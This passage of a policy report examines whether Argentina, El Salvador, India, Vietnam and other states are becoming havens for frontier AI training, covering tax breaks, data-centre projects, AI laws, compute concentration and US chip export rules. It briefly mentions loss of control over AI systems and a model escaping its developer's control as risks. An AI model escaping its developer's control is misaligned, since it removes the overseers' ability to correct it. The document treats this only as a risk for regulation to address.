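The bill has also met opposition in Argentina. Elisa Carrió, leader of the anti-corruption Civic Coalition party, warned in an open letter that leaving AI unregulated would turn the country into a "social experiment" at the expense of people's freedom and privacy. She linked the plan to Peter Thiel, an American investor and opponent of AI regulation who had met Milei in Buenos Aires in April. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune expected Milei to struggle to get the bill through a divided Congress.

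A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, would permit AI-run companies and still hold people responsible for them. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* would give an automated company full legal personality and limited liability. But the company would always need a named person living in Argentina who answered for the lawful operation of its systems and for its duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, the administrators and any shareholders who had tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. Larger or riskier companies would have to insure against damage to others, and every automated company would have to keep records from which a court could reconstruct its important decisions.

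Both bills regulate how a company is set up and who pays its debts. Neither would relieve a frontier developer of a duty to test its models, because Argentina has no such duty. A developer with thousands of employees also has no use for the non-human corporation, which can operate without employees.

### Tax breaks with a 30-year guarantee

Argentina's most valuable offer to a data centre is its incentive scheme for large investments, known by its Spanish initials, RIGI. According to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*, approved projects pay corporate income tax at 25% and are guaranteed that their tax, customs and currency rules will not change for 30 years. Investors can also take their money out of the country without the central bank's approval, which matters because Argentina has a long history of currency controls.

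In May 2026 the government proposed a more generous version, the Super RIGI, for industries that barely exist in Argentina. It names data centres, requires an investment of at least $1 billion and cuts the income tax rate to 15%.

The bill would also let companies deduct their investment from taxable profit much sooner. El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026) gives the schedule as 60% in the first year and 20% in each of the next two. A company with enough profit that spent $1 billion could cut its tax bill by $90 million in the first year and $30 million in each of the next two. A new data centre may make no profit at first, but companies could carry losses forward indefinitely.

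The lower house approved the Super RIGI in June 2026, as Bertolotti reported in *Diputados aprobó el Súper RIGI*. In September the government still lacked the signatures it needed for a Senate committee report, even after making concessions to its allies. M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026) lists two of them: large data centres would need their own electrical substations, and local suppliers would receive a minimum share of the work.

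The committees finally issued a favourable report on 20 November. In *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*, a critical article for the news site El Destape, Premici (2026) writes that the local suppliers' share is 20% but "subject to market conditions". Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* lists the bill among 11 on the agenda for special sessions of Congress between 1 and 31 December. The Senate had not yet voted on it when the sessions opened. If the Senate passes the amended text, the bill must return to the lower house.

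The Senate began with the budget on 3 December, according to Perfil's *Milei sumó a extraordinarias dos proyectos de aliados clave* (2026). That day the government added to the agenda another tax scheme for investments, covering those of $12 million or more over two years. The Senate had already passed it in October by 60 votes to 2. Tax breaks for investors evidently have support well beyond Milei's own party, so they may outlast his presidency more easily than a promise not to regulate AI.

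The guarantee in the Super RIGI could also restrict future safety rules. Premici writes that for 30 years it would protect projects from any change in tax, currency, economic or environmental law that reduced their profits, and would let foreign tribunals hear disputes. Investors could seek compensation abroad if Argentina broke the guarantee, which makes it more credible than an ordinary law.

It is unclear whether an AI safety law would count as a change in economic law. If it did, a later government that wanted to inspect large training runs might have to exempt the protected data centres or compensate their owners. In that case, Argentina's tax scheme would have limited the country's power to regulate AI before it had any AI rules. But the protection would belong to the investment project, so a developer that only rented computing there might not be able to rely on it.

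### Stargate Argentina

The best test of Argentina's offer is a data centre planned for Patagonia, in the south of the country. On 10 October 2025, about two weeks before midterm elections, Milei's office announced Stargate Argentina, a project of OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy. It would have a capacity of up to 500 megawatts and cost up to $25 billion.

OpenAI had committed to much less than those figures suggest. *Argentina's AI opportunity* (OpenAI, 2025), published four days later, described a letter of intent "to explore" a large data centre. Sur Energy would develop the site and assemble partners, while OpenAI welcomed the "potential opportunity" to buy the computing. The statement gave no cost. Sur Energy's co-founder Emiliano Kargieman told an interviewer that the money would come from investment funds and that OpenAI had committed to buying the data centre's computing power.

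In its statement, OpenAI praised Argentina's clean energy, its growing number of ChatGPT users and its software developers, but did not mention light regulation. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026), Kargieman acknowledged several times that the investment would be impossible without one government policy, RIGI. The letter of intent came eight months before Milei's article and the bill on non-human corporations, so neither can have prompted it, although Reidel had been promising light regulation since 2024.

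Kargieman had hoped to start building in 2026 and to open the first part early in 2027. But by May 2026 nobody had applied to include the project in RIGI, Argentina's economy ministry confirmed to the newspaper Perfil. The government had approved 17 other projects and was considering 23 more. Darío Clemente, a researcher who monitors the scheme for an environmental group, said his team did not count Stargate among the announced projects because it had no reliable timetable, cost or location.

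In August, Kargieman told Bloomberg Línea that he was still working with the province of Neuquén to find a site for the project, and that it was up to OpenAI to sign the final contract. When Leila Miller reported this for Reuters in September, neither OpenAI nor Kargieman responded to requests for an interview.

Reidel left as head of the state nuclear company in February 2026. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune reports that he resigned amid a corruption scandal. Argentina's economy minister had singled him out for praise when the government announced Stargate, and he had helped introduce Milei to American technology leaders. A foreign company that had relied on personal contacts in the government therefore lost one of the most important.

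### The other data centre projects

Several less famous companies are pursuing sites in Argentina. Miller's report gives their plans as they stood in September 2026.

| Project | Planned capacity | Stated cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Argentina, Patagonia | Up to 500 MW | Up to $25 billion | Letter of intent, no final contract |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | Up to 500 MW | Almost $900 million for electrical infrastructure | Hoped for initial agreements by the end of 2026 |
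| Green Capital, Chubut | 300 MW at first | $3 billion | Leasing land and seeking investors |
| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW at first | $1.4 billion | Seeking investors |
| Bahía Blanca free trade zone | 30 MW at first | Not stated | Construction of an IT park had begun |

The costs are not directly comparable. Stargate's works out at $50 million per megawatt, Green Capital's at $10 million and FlexDomes's at about $12 million. This is probably because the Stargate figure includes the AI chips, while the other two cover mainly buildings and power. If so, someone else would still have to supply the chips, the most expensive part, for the Green Capital and FlexDomes data centres.

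The developers chose Patagonia for its cool weather, wind, cheap shale gas and empty land. Argentina also has no organised opposition to data centres yet, whereas American companies increasingly face local campaigns over electricity bills and water. Companies may therefore find it easier to get permission to build in Argentina, which is a regulatory attraction, but one that has little to do with the safety of AI models.

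Light AI regulation has not put Argentina ahead of its neighbours. Argentina had only small data centres, mostly around Buenos Aires, while Amazon was proceeding with a very large one in Chile and Google was building one in Uruguay. Salesforce, an American software company, has announced $500 million of investment in Argentine AI over five years, but it is not a frontier developer. Thiel's known investments in Argentina are a house in Buenos Aires and a 1% stake in Vista Energy, an oil producer.

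Political uncertainty has made investors cautious. The American industry group iMasons postponed a tour of Patagonian sites three times, most recently until February 2027, and its Latin American co-chair, Luis Schilling, said that companies "would feel more comfortable if Milei was re-elected". Others were waiting for the Super RIGI. This caution fits the evidence that low taxes brought more American investment to tax havens only if they were better governed. A company that doubts that a tax guarantee will survive the next election has even less reason to rely on a promise about AI rules, because no foreign tribunal would enforce that promise.

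Miller's report also mentions weak infrastructure and poor connectivity. Argentina joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, in June 2026, but membership alone does not provide infrastructure. Argentina's slow progress therefore does not show whether light regulation would have been enough in a country that was otherwise ready.

### El Salvador's AI law

El Salvador had already tried to become a centre for cryptocurrency. In 2021, under President Nayib Bukele, it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. A 2023 law exempted technology companies from income tax and several other taxes for 15 years.

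El Salvador's law on promoting AI followed early in 2025. It set up a national AI agency and a register of developers, and offered further tax breaks. Its most unusual provision exempts developers from liability when other people misuse their systems or when someone uses them abroad. Argentina's protection for AI developers, by contrast, was still a bill when Milei promoted it.

Such an exemption removes one of a developer's reasons to install safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance of a misuse that would cause $500 million of damage. It prevents $5 million of expected damage, so a developer that had to pay for the damage would install it. A developer with no liability would leave it out to save $1 million, unless it feared for its reputation.

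The exemption for use abroad applies regardless of harm outside El Salvador, but El Salvador cannot override other countries' laws. Someone injured in the United States could still try to sue the developer there, and a frontier developer with American customers and assets would have a lot to lose. The exemption is more useful to a small company with no assets abroad for a court to seize.

There is no public sign that any frontier developer has registered under the law or moved its training to El Salvador. In December 2025 the government and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a plan to provide xAI's chatbot Grok to more than a million public school pupils. The agreement was to supply a finished model and did not require xAI to move its training from the United States. Any country with a school system could have made a similar agreement.

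El Salvador's economy would have difficulty supporting a frontier developer's data centres. The country produces about $35 billion of goods and services a year, and a project on the scale announced for Stargate Argentina would cost roughly 70% of that.

El Salvador has had more success with a company that needed little equipment. Tether, which issues the largest cryptocurrency linked to the dollar, announced in January 2025 that it would make El Salvador its headquarters after obtaining a licence there. The decision came before the AI law, so it is not evidence of that law's effect. But it suggests that a small country can attract a business that can move easily by offering a legal status designed for it. Tether wanted a licence, which only a government with some rules can provide.

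### A haven for training and a haven for AI-run businesses

Neither country is yet a haven for frontier training. Both have weaker AI rules than California or the EU, but neither has attracted any frontier training. The closest either has come is OpenAI's unsigned contract in Argentina, which the local developer says depends on tax and currency rules.

This is only weak evidence against havens forming, because developers have had little to escape. No government has yet imposed a compulsory wait between models or a veto over training. To use invented figures, suppose that under such mild conditions the chance that a frontier developer would have moved to one of the two countries by now is 20% if the haven theory is right and 2% if the opposing theory is right. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely should then lower the probability of the haven theory only from 50%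 to about 45% after seeing no move.

Argentina also has a history of high inflation and sudden policy changes, and El Salvador has a small economy. A richer, more predictable state that offered the same freedom might do better. The two cases are therefore better evidence of the value of a promise from these particular governments than of whether any developer would accept such a promise.

A haven for AI-run businesses could develop much sooner. Such a business could incorporate in Buenos Aires, rent computing in Virginia and use a model trained in San Francisco. Argentina would need only a registration office and courts that recognised the company. It could earn fees from thousands of small customers, as the Cayman Islands does from trusts, without attracting a large data centre.

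The companies would still have to deal with foreign banks, which would want to know who controlled an account, and American cloud providers, which could refuse customers they could not identify. These firms might accept a company without shareholders if it had a respectable human representative, but only the least careful might accept one created to hide fraud. If Argentina passes its bill, the first businesses to come will therefore most likely be small ones that need the new legal form. The developers of the models they run on would not need to leave California.

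## What India, Vietnam and other emerging economies chose

Unlike Argentina and El Salvador, most emerging economies that want AI investment have not advertised light AI regulation to investors, so they are a better test of whether governments weaken safety rules to compete. India, Vietnam, Brazil, Malaysia and Kazakhstan all expect AI to speed up their growth. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed general AI laws anyway, and the other three are working on them.

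### India's tax holiday for data centres

India has competed openly on tax. In February 2026 its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced that foreign companies serving the rest of the world from Indian data centres would pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047. According to Bloomberg's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026), the government had already relaxed land-use rules for data centres and given them infrastructure status, which makes it easier for their operators to borrow.

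The government said it was responding to competition from other countries. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an official explanation of the policy, says that countries are competing for data centres, which need a large upfront investment and take years to pay for themselves. It says a long tax holiday would give investors certainty.

*Rewiring digital nexus* (2026), by the tax lawyers Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, describes the version that became law. The government must name each foreign company that qualifies. The company can't own or operate any part of the data centre, so it has to buy the service from an Indian company, which may be its own subsidiary. It must sell to customers in India through an Indian reseller, and India taxes the reseller and the data centre as usual.

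In a hypothetical example, the Indian subsidiary of a foreign cloud company spends $100 million a year running a data centre. It charges its parent $115 million, because Indian tax officials will accept a 15% margin without detailed checks. At a tax rate of 25%, the subsidiary pays $3.75 million on its $15 million profit. The parent sells the computing to customers outside India for $200 million, and India does not tax the $85 million this leaves the parent before its other costs.

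Without the exemption, India might have taxed part of the $85 million. Indian tax authorities had sometimes decided that equipment in the country gave a foreign company a taxable presence there, even if the company did not own the equipment. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a 2018 ruling against MasterCard over card-processing machines that belonged to its Indian subsidiary. If officials had attributed half of the $85 million to India and taxed it at 35%, the bill would have been about $15 million, four times the subsidiary's tax bill.

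The exemption suits companies that host computing better than those that sell AI. Vasudevan and colleagues think it clearly covers a company that resells storage or computing. They are less sure about a streaming service that sells subscriptions and uses an Indian data centre only in the background. A developer selling chatbot subscriptions might face the same uncertainty.

The tax holiday did not cause most of the investment that officials cite in its favour. Two weeks after Sitharaman's announcement, the government counted nearly $70 billion of data centre investment already under way and another $90 billion announced. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion data centre project in Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, before the tax holiday and before India published the guidelines that confirmed its light approach to AI regulation. There is no public sign that a frontier developer has moved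 its training to India.

### Why India did without an AI law, and why it may now pass one

India released its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. A government statement to parliament that December, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), said the guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. Industry regulators would enforce existing laws on information technology and data protection. The government saw no need for a general AI law "at this stage".

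One of the seven principles in India's AI governance guidelines is "innovation over restraint", which the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) summarises as giving responsible innovation priority over caution when all else is equal. The summary lists loss of control over AI systems among the risks and notes that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and compulsory human oversight in sensitive sectors, and leaves new laws for emerging risks to the long term.

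S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, explained why the government preferred not to write new AI rules in a December 2025 speech, reported in PTI's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). He said that India already had many laws, that he preferred not to add another unless it was necessary, and that he did not want to obstruct innovation. But he also said that India wanted to use AI in farming, manufacturing, healthcare and finance, and was not trying to control the most computing power or the core technology.

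None of these reasons for light regulation is about attracting frontier developers. A government that hoped to bring OpenAI or Anthropic to Bangalore would be unlikely to announce that it wasn't pursuing the core technology. Officials may not list all their motives, and the guidelines do mention global competitiveness. But when it announced the tax holiday, the same government said openly that it was competing.

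India had already removed one AI safety rule. In March 2024 the IT ministry told technology companies to obtain government approval before launching new AI tools, but it withdrew the requirement within weeks under pressure from industry. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to a wish not to stifle innovation. The rule applied to products launched for Indian users, wherever the AI was trained, so withdrawing it gave developers no reason to train in India.

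Since then the government has moved towards regulation. In February 2026 it introduced binding rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content. In July, Krishnan said the world increasingly believed AI needed regulation. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quotes him as saying even the United States, once "the loudest voice against AI regulation", was restricting access to certain frontier models.

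In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and called safety its most important subject, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks had crossed a threshold and now required a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry blamed recent advances in AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

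India therefore has no frontier safety duties yet, and it is unclear whether a future law would cover training or only the use of AI. But in ten months the government went from seeing no need for a law to saying that one was necessary, and a large data centre usually takes longer than that to build. A developer that chose India in December 2025 for its light regulation might face a new law by the time its data centre opens.

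### Vietnam added rules while it pursued growth

Vietnam has adopted AI safety rules even though it wants to be one of the leading countries in Southeast Asia for AI research, an ambition reported in VietNamNet's *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development*. Its National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers research and development as well as the sale and use of AI systems.

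Vietnam's AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and providers must classify their own before releasing them. Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's new AI law balances innovation push with tight state control* lists the duties for high-risk systems: risk assessment, human oversight, registration in a national database and incident reporting. Foreign providers of these systems also need a contact point in Vietnam. Kashyap (2026) explains in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that if a system requires certification before use, the provider must have a business or an authorised representative there.

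Systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are used in healthcare, education or finance. They can keep running in the meantime unless they create serious risks.

Two days before Vietnam's law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium. CCIA (2026) pointed out that the government had not finished the detailed regulations and that companies had little time to study them, but Vietnam went ahead on schedule.

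The complaints continued after the government issued a decree with the details. In May, several associations wrote to the prime minister, arguing that the decree's strict approach and timetable, especially for new systems, could delay products and constrain innovation. BSA's *Joint Industry Association Concerns Regarding Decree* (2026) summarises their requests, including that general-purpose AI should not count as high or medium risk by default. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose AI systems, so the dispute directly concerns the frontier developers' products.

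Vietnam could refuse because the companies wanted its roughly 100 million people as customers. Most of the duties apply to systems offered or used in Vietnam, wherever the developer trained them. A company could avoid these duties by leaving the market, but not by moving its research. Vietnamese startups are the least able to avoid the duties, and some told Tech Policy Press that the paperwork could slow them down.

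According to EqualOcean, a business research firm, the government offered those startups a national AI development fund in return, along with supervised trial schemes in which small companies can test new systems with simpler approvals and without full liability for violations. Vietnam does loosen its rules to encourage innovation, but for small companies under supervision.

It's too early to know how strictly Vietnam will enforce the law, since the first deadline for existing systems has not arrived. Vietnam could still compete through lax enforcement, as some American states seem to have done with pollution rules.

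### Brazil, Malaysia and Kazakhstan

Brazil has combined tax relief for data centres with plans for stricter AI rules. Its Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also approve it. The bill would ban some uses of AI, impose duties on high-risk systems and make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training. Like the British copyright rules that OpenAI opposed, the payment requirement would give developers a reason to train their models abroad.

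Brazil's government created its tax scheme, Redata, in September 2025 through a temporary decree that only Congress could make permanent. Redata suspended federal taxes on data centre equipment. In exchange, companies had to use clean power and reserve a tenth of their computing capacity for the Brazilian market. The scheme offered no relief from AI safety rules.

Malaysia is the clearest case of regulation pushing computing across a border, though the regulation concerned land and electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much power. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water, where land and power were cheaper and they could get permission to build. Johor now has one of the largest clusters of data centres in Southeast Asia. It comes close to meeting all three conditions for a regulatory haven, but only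 for hosting.

Johor was permissive at first, but it soon began to reject applications as the data centres strained its water and power supplies. Malaysia is also preparing a general AI law. According to Kashyap, the digital minister told parliament in October 2026 that the AI Governance Bill would arrive early in 2027 and complement sector-specific laws.

Kazakhstan hopes to become a centre for computing in Central Asia. It created a ministry for AI in 2025, and that November its president signed an AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law bans some uses, such as systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, and requires labels on synthetic content. Kazakhstan had no powerful AI industry demanding these rules, and few nearby rivals had similar ones. A government trying to attract investment with the weakest rules in its region would not have passed the law.

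### The Gulf states

In early 2025, the Tony Blair Institute found that neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates, the two high-income exceptions, had a law specifically on AI, though both had issued principles for its responsible use.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further than a promise of light regulation by placing some data centres in the country under foreign law. The Saudi communications regulator published the draft for consultation in April 2025, and it describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government could run a "private hub" for its own use, rather like an embassy for data. A company could run an "extended hub" under the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi provider would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities had approved.

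This resembles a ship's flag of convenience, because physical location would no longer decide which law applied. A company could use it to escape strict rules if Saudi Arabia approved a state with weak ones. But a French bank that stored its data in a hub governed by French law would still have to follow French rules. The draft seems intended to reassure such customers that Saudi authorities could not read their data. The draft also cannot override another country's law, so a Californian developer using a hub would keep its duties in California.

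The United Arab Emirates accepted tighter security to obtain American technology. When it and the United States announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diverting chips to other countries. These safeguards address theft and smuggling but do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Still, a developer that went to Abu Dhabi to avoid American oversight would find the American government already involved in the site.

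| Country | Tax, power and land incentives | AI safety duties | Stated reason | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Tax holiday to 2047, easier land use | Approval rule dropped in 2024; deepfake rules added in 2026; general law promised | Tax: competition for data centres. Light rules: innovation and wider use of AI | Nearly $70 billion of data centres under way by February 2026 |
| Vietnam | AI development fund | Added by law from March 2026 | Human responsibility for important decisions | Nvidia research centre, agreed before the law |
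| Brazil | Temporary tax relief on equipment from September 2025 | Bill passed by the Senate would add them | Tax: more computing inside Brazil. Bill: protection of rights | TikTok data centre announced |
| Malaysia | Tax allowances, land and power in Johor | Bill due early in 2027 | A framework to complement sector laws | Large data centre cluster |
| Kazakhstan | Land and power for a planned data centre zone | Added by law from January 2026 | Safe use of AI alongside growth | State supercomputer with Nvidia chips |
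| Saudi Arabia | Cheap energy, state investment | Draft law would apply foreign law in some data centres | Attracting foreign data and computing | Large projects announced |
| United Arab Emirates | Cheap energy, state investment | Security safeguards agreed with the United States | Access to American technology | Stargate UAE, planned at 1 gigawatt |

India's is the only government in the table that withdrew an AI safety duty, which it did in 2024. Incentives for data centres are common, and several governments offered them in the same years that they added AI rules. The table doesn't include rules that governments considered but never proposed. Konisky's survey of American officials suggests that competition may more often stop governments from proposing rules than lead them to withdraw existing ones.

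### Pressure from Washington

Governments might also keep their rules weak because the United States asks them to. A country that fears American tariffs may drop an AI bill even if it has no chance of attracting a developer, and regardless of what its neighbours decide.

At a meeting in early September 2026, the United States asked members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, to limit new AI rules. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, promoted guidelines called the Carolina Principles. According to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, governments that signed up would rely on existing law where they could, avoid writing entirely new regulatory systems for AI, and make new rules only for truly novel situations. TechRadar cited a Reuters report that China had signed up, though China had not confirmed it.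 At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged governments to set up safety testing.

The principles can't explain India's light approach, because India had published its guidelines ten months earlier. They didn't stop India from changing course either, since Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper about five weeks after the meeting. India could also argue that the exception for novel situations covers frontier AI, because no existing law deals with a model that escapes its developer's control.

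If every G20 member followed the principles, safety rules might be weaker everywhere, but havens would be less likely, because India could not attract a developer with light regulation that Brazil, France and the United States also offered.

Trade agreements give Washington more leverage than guidelines do. In an agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies or discriminate against their digital services. This promise does not prohibit an AI safety law. But a law that applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's main duties do, would mostly affect American companies, so American negotiators could call it discriminatory. Malaysia has nevertheless continued to prepare its AI bill.

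Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that Argentina also joined, gives governments another reason to stay on good terms with Washington, because members hope for easier access to chips and investment. India joined in February 2026. Krishnan said that India had since compared ideas about AI regulation with other Pax Silica members and with the European Union.

American pressure does not always favour weaker rules. Washington asked the G20 for lighter AI regulation and the United Arab Emirates for tighter security. Both requests protected American companies' market position. A developer could not count on a government partnered with the United States not to interfere.

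### Rules that nobody can enforce

Some governments have weak rules because they lack the staff to write or enforce stronger ones. The Tony Blair Institute describes regulators in poorer countries that have few AI specialists, lose skilled people to richer countries and struggle to keep up with the technology. By March 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies, and none had comprehensive AI regulation.

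More African governments are writing AI laws, but Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, two scholars of technology law, doubt these laws will achieve much. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), they point out that many African countries passed data protection laws but never set up the bodies to enforce them, or didn't give those bodies enough money. An AI law could go unenforced for the same reasons.

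Yilma and Mutung'u also object to the content of the new laws. Bills in Kenya and Ethiopia copy the EU's method of sorting AI systems by risk. Europe designed that method for mature markets with well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. The scholars want African governments to start with how companies and public bodies actually use AI in Africa, and who suffers when it fails. Content moderation systems, for instance, perform poorly in African languages.

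Vietnam's law invites the same criticism because, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, it takes many of its concepts from the EU. Kashyap suggests a way to make such a law work. A regulator may be unable to force a foreign developer to comply, but it can hold the Vietnamese bank or hospital that chose the model responsible for checking it. Singapore already expects its banks to test their AI systems before and after they begin using them, although the guidance is not binding.

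This method works for AI that a country buys. It would not cover a developer that trained a model in the country and used it only internally, because no local bank or hospital would be involved. A regulator would need its own experts to examine that work.

Countries with limited regulatory capacity are not always lenient. In July 2024, Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million for violating data protection rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute. That is 220 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's frontier AI law. A developer that chose a country because it had no AI law could still face heavy penalties under the country's other laws.

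Most emerging economies lack rules for frontier AI, and a simpler explanation than competition or American pressure is that they mostly use AI rather than make it. The Tony Blair Institute argues that these two groups of countries have different interests in regulation. A government whose citizens use models trained in California has good reason to regulate deepfakes and automated loan decisions, but little reason to write rules for training runs that nobody conducts on its territory.

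The reason a country's rules are weak affects how long they will stay weak. A government that never considered frontier training has not promised to leave it unregulated, and the arrival of a frontier developer looking for a haven would be an obvious occasion to start regulating it.

Poorer governments also have fewer incentives besides weak rules to offer AI developers. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves them little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and recommends that they focus on adopting the technology. That could tempt them to compete by deregulating, but Kenya and Ethiopia, which have much less to spend than India or Brazil, are drafting AI laws instead.

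## Whether the computing can move

Light rules are useful to a frontier developer only if the country also has enough chips and electricity to train a model, and few emerging economies do. Malaysia is the clearest exception outside China. One data centre in the state of Johor has about 40% of the computing capacity of the largest US site.

### What frontier training needs

Developers rarely say how many chips they used to train their latest models, so the size of their data centres is the best guide. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this size from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its unit is the H100 equivalent, which expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same work.

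The largest site by this measure is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside the owner, so a single training run may be able to use only part of the site. DayOne operates the Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the owner of the site's chips as unknown.

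| | Colossus 2, Memphis | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100 equivalents) | 1,475,000 | 584,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 1,246 MW | 473 MW |
| Estimated cost | About $47 billion | $17.9 billion |
| Time from clearing land to about 240 MW | 8 months | 32 months |
| Operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

The cost of Colossus 2 is a calculation from the rate in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utilities for the other $12 billion. The last row of the table uses the formula

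operations = chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × share of peak speed × seconds

where 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is the number of 8-bit operations an H100 can do in a second. The 40% share of peak speed is an assumption. On these figures Colossus 2 would pass California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, in about a day. Nusajaya would take two and a half days.

Nusajaya is also larger than the first Colossus, which was the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts and $7 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). So an emerging economy can physically host computing at what was frontier scale less than two years ago.

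But Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, Nusajaya is about nine months behind. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, which would cost about $86 billion at the same rate. Stargate Argentina would be less than a quarter of that size if it is built to its full 500 megawatts.

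Whether the computing can move also depends on how fast sites can be built. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. DayOne's Nusajaya site took four times as long as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach about 240 megawatts. The comparison is a little unfair to DayOne, because SpaceXAI started next to an existing building and DayOne may have built only as fast as it found customers.

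### Where the world's compute is

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a summary by the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI, reports that the United States has about 75% of frontier AI compute, China 15%, the European Union less than 5%, and all other countries together about 5%. That last group includes India, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states, but also Britain, Japan and Canada. MUFG describes the American share as compute that the United States "controls", which may include American companies' chips in other countries.

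Ownership is almost as concentrated as location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, which would leave about 5 million for all other owners. That is more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2, but it includes the chips in China and those that SpaceXAI owns.

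Even a rich region could not quickly change the distribution of compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that if Europe decided in 2026 to raise its share from 5% to 15%, most of the new capacity would open only in 2030 or 2031.

### Chips and the licences to import them

A country that wants to become a haven first needs a supplier of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, and Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, can't yet replace Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

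A country that wants to host frontier training needs chips that the United States can control, even though a Taiwanese factory makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the current licensing rules in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

The rule added licence requirements for five countries where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also restored older requirements for three groups of countries. Those groups have long included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as well as China.

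| Host state | Does an exporter need a licence to send advanced chips there? |
|---|---|
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan | Yes |
| India, Argentina, El Salvador | Not because of the destination, but yes if the chips will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |
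| China | Yes |

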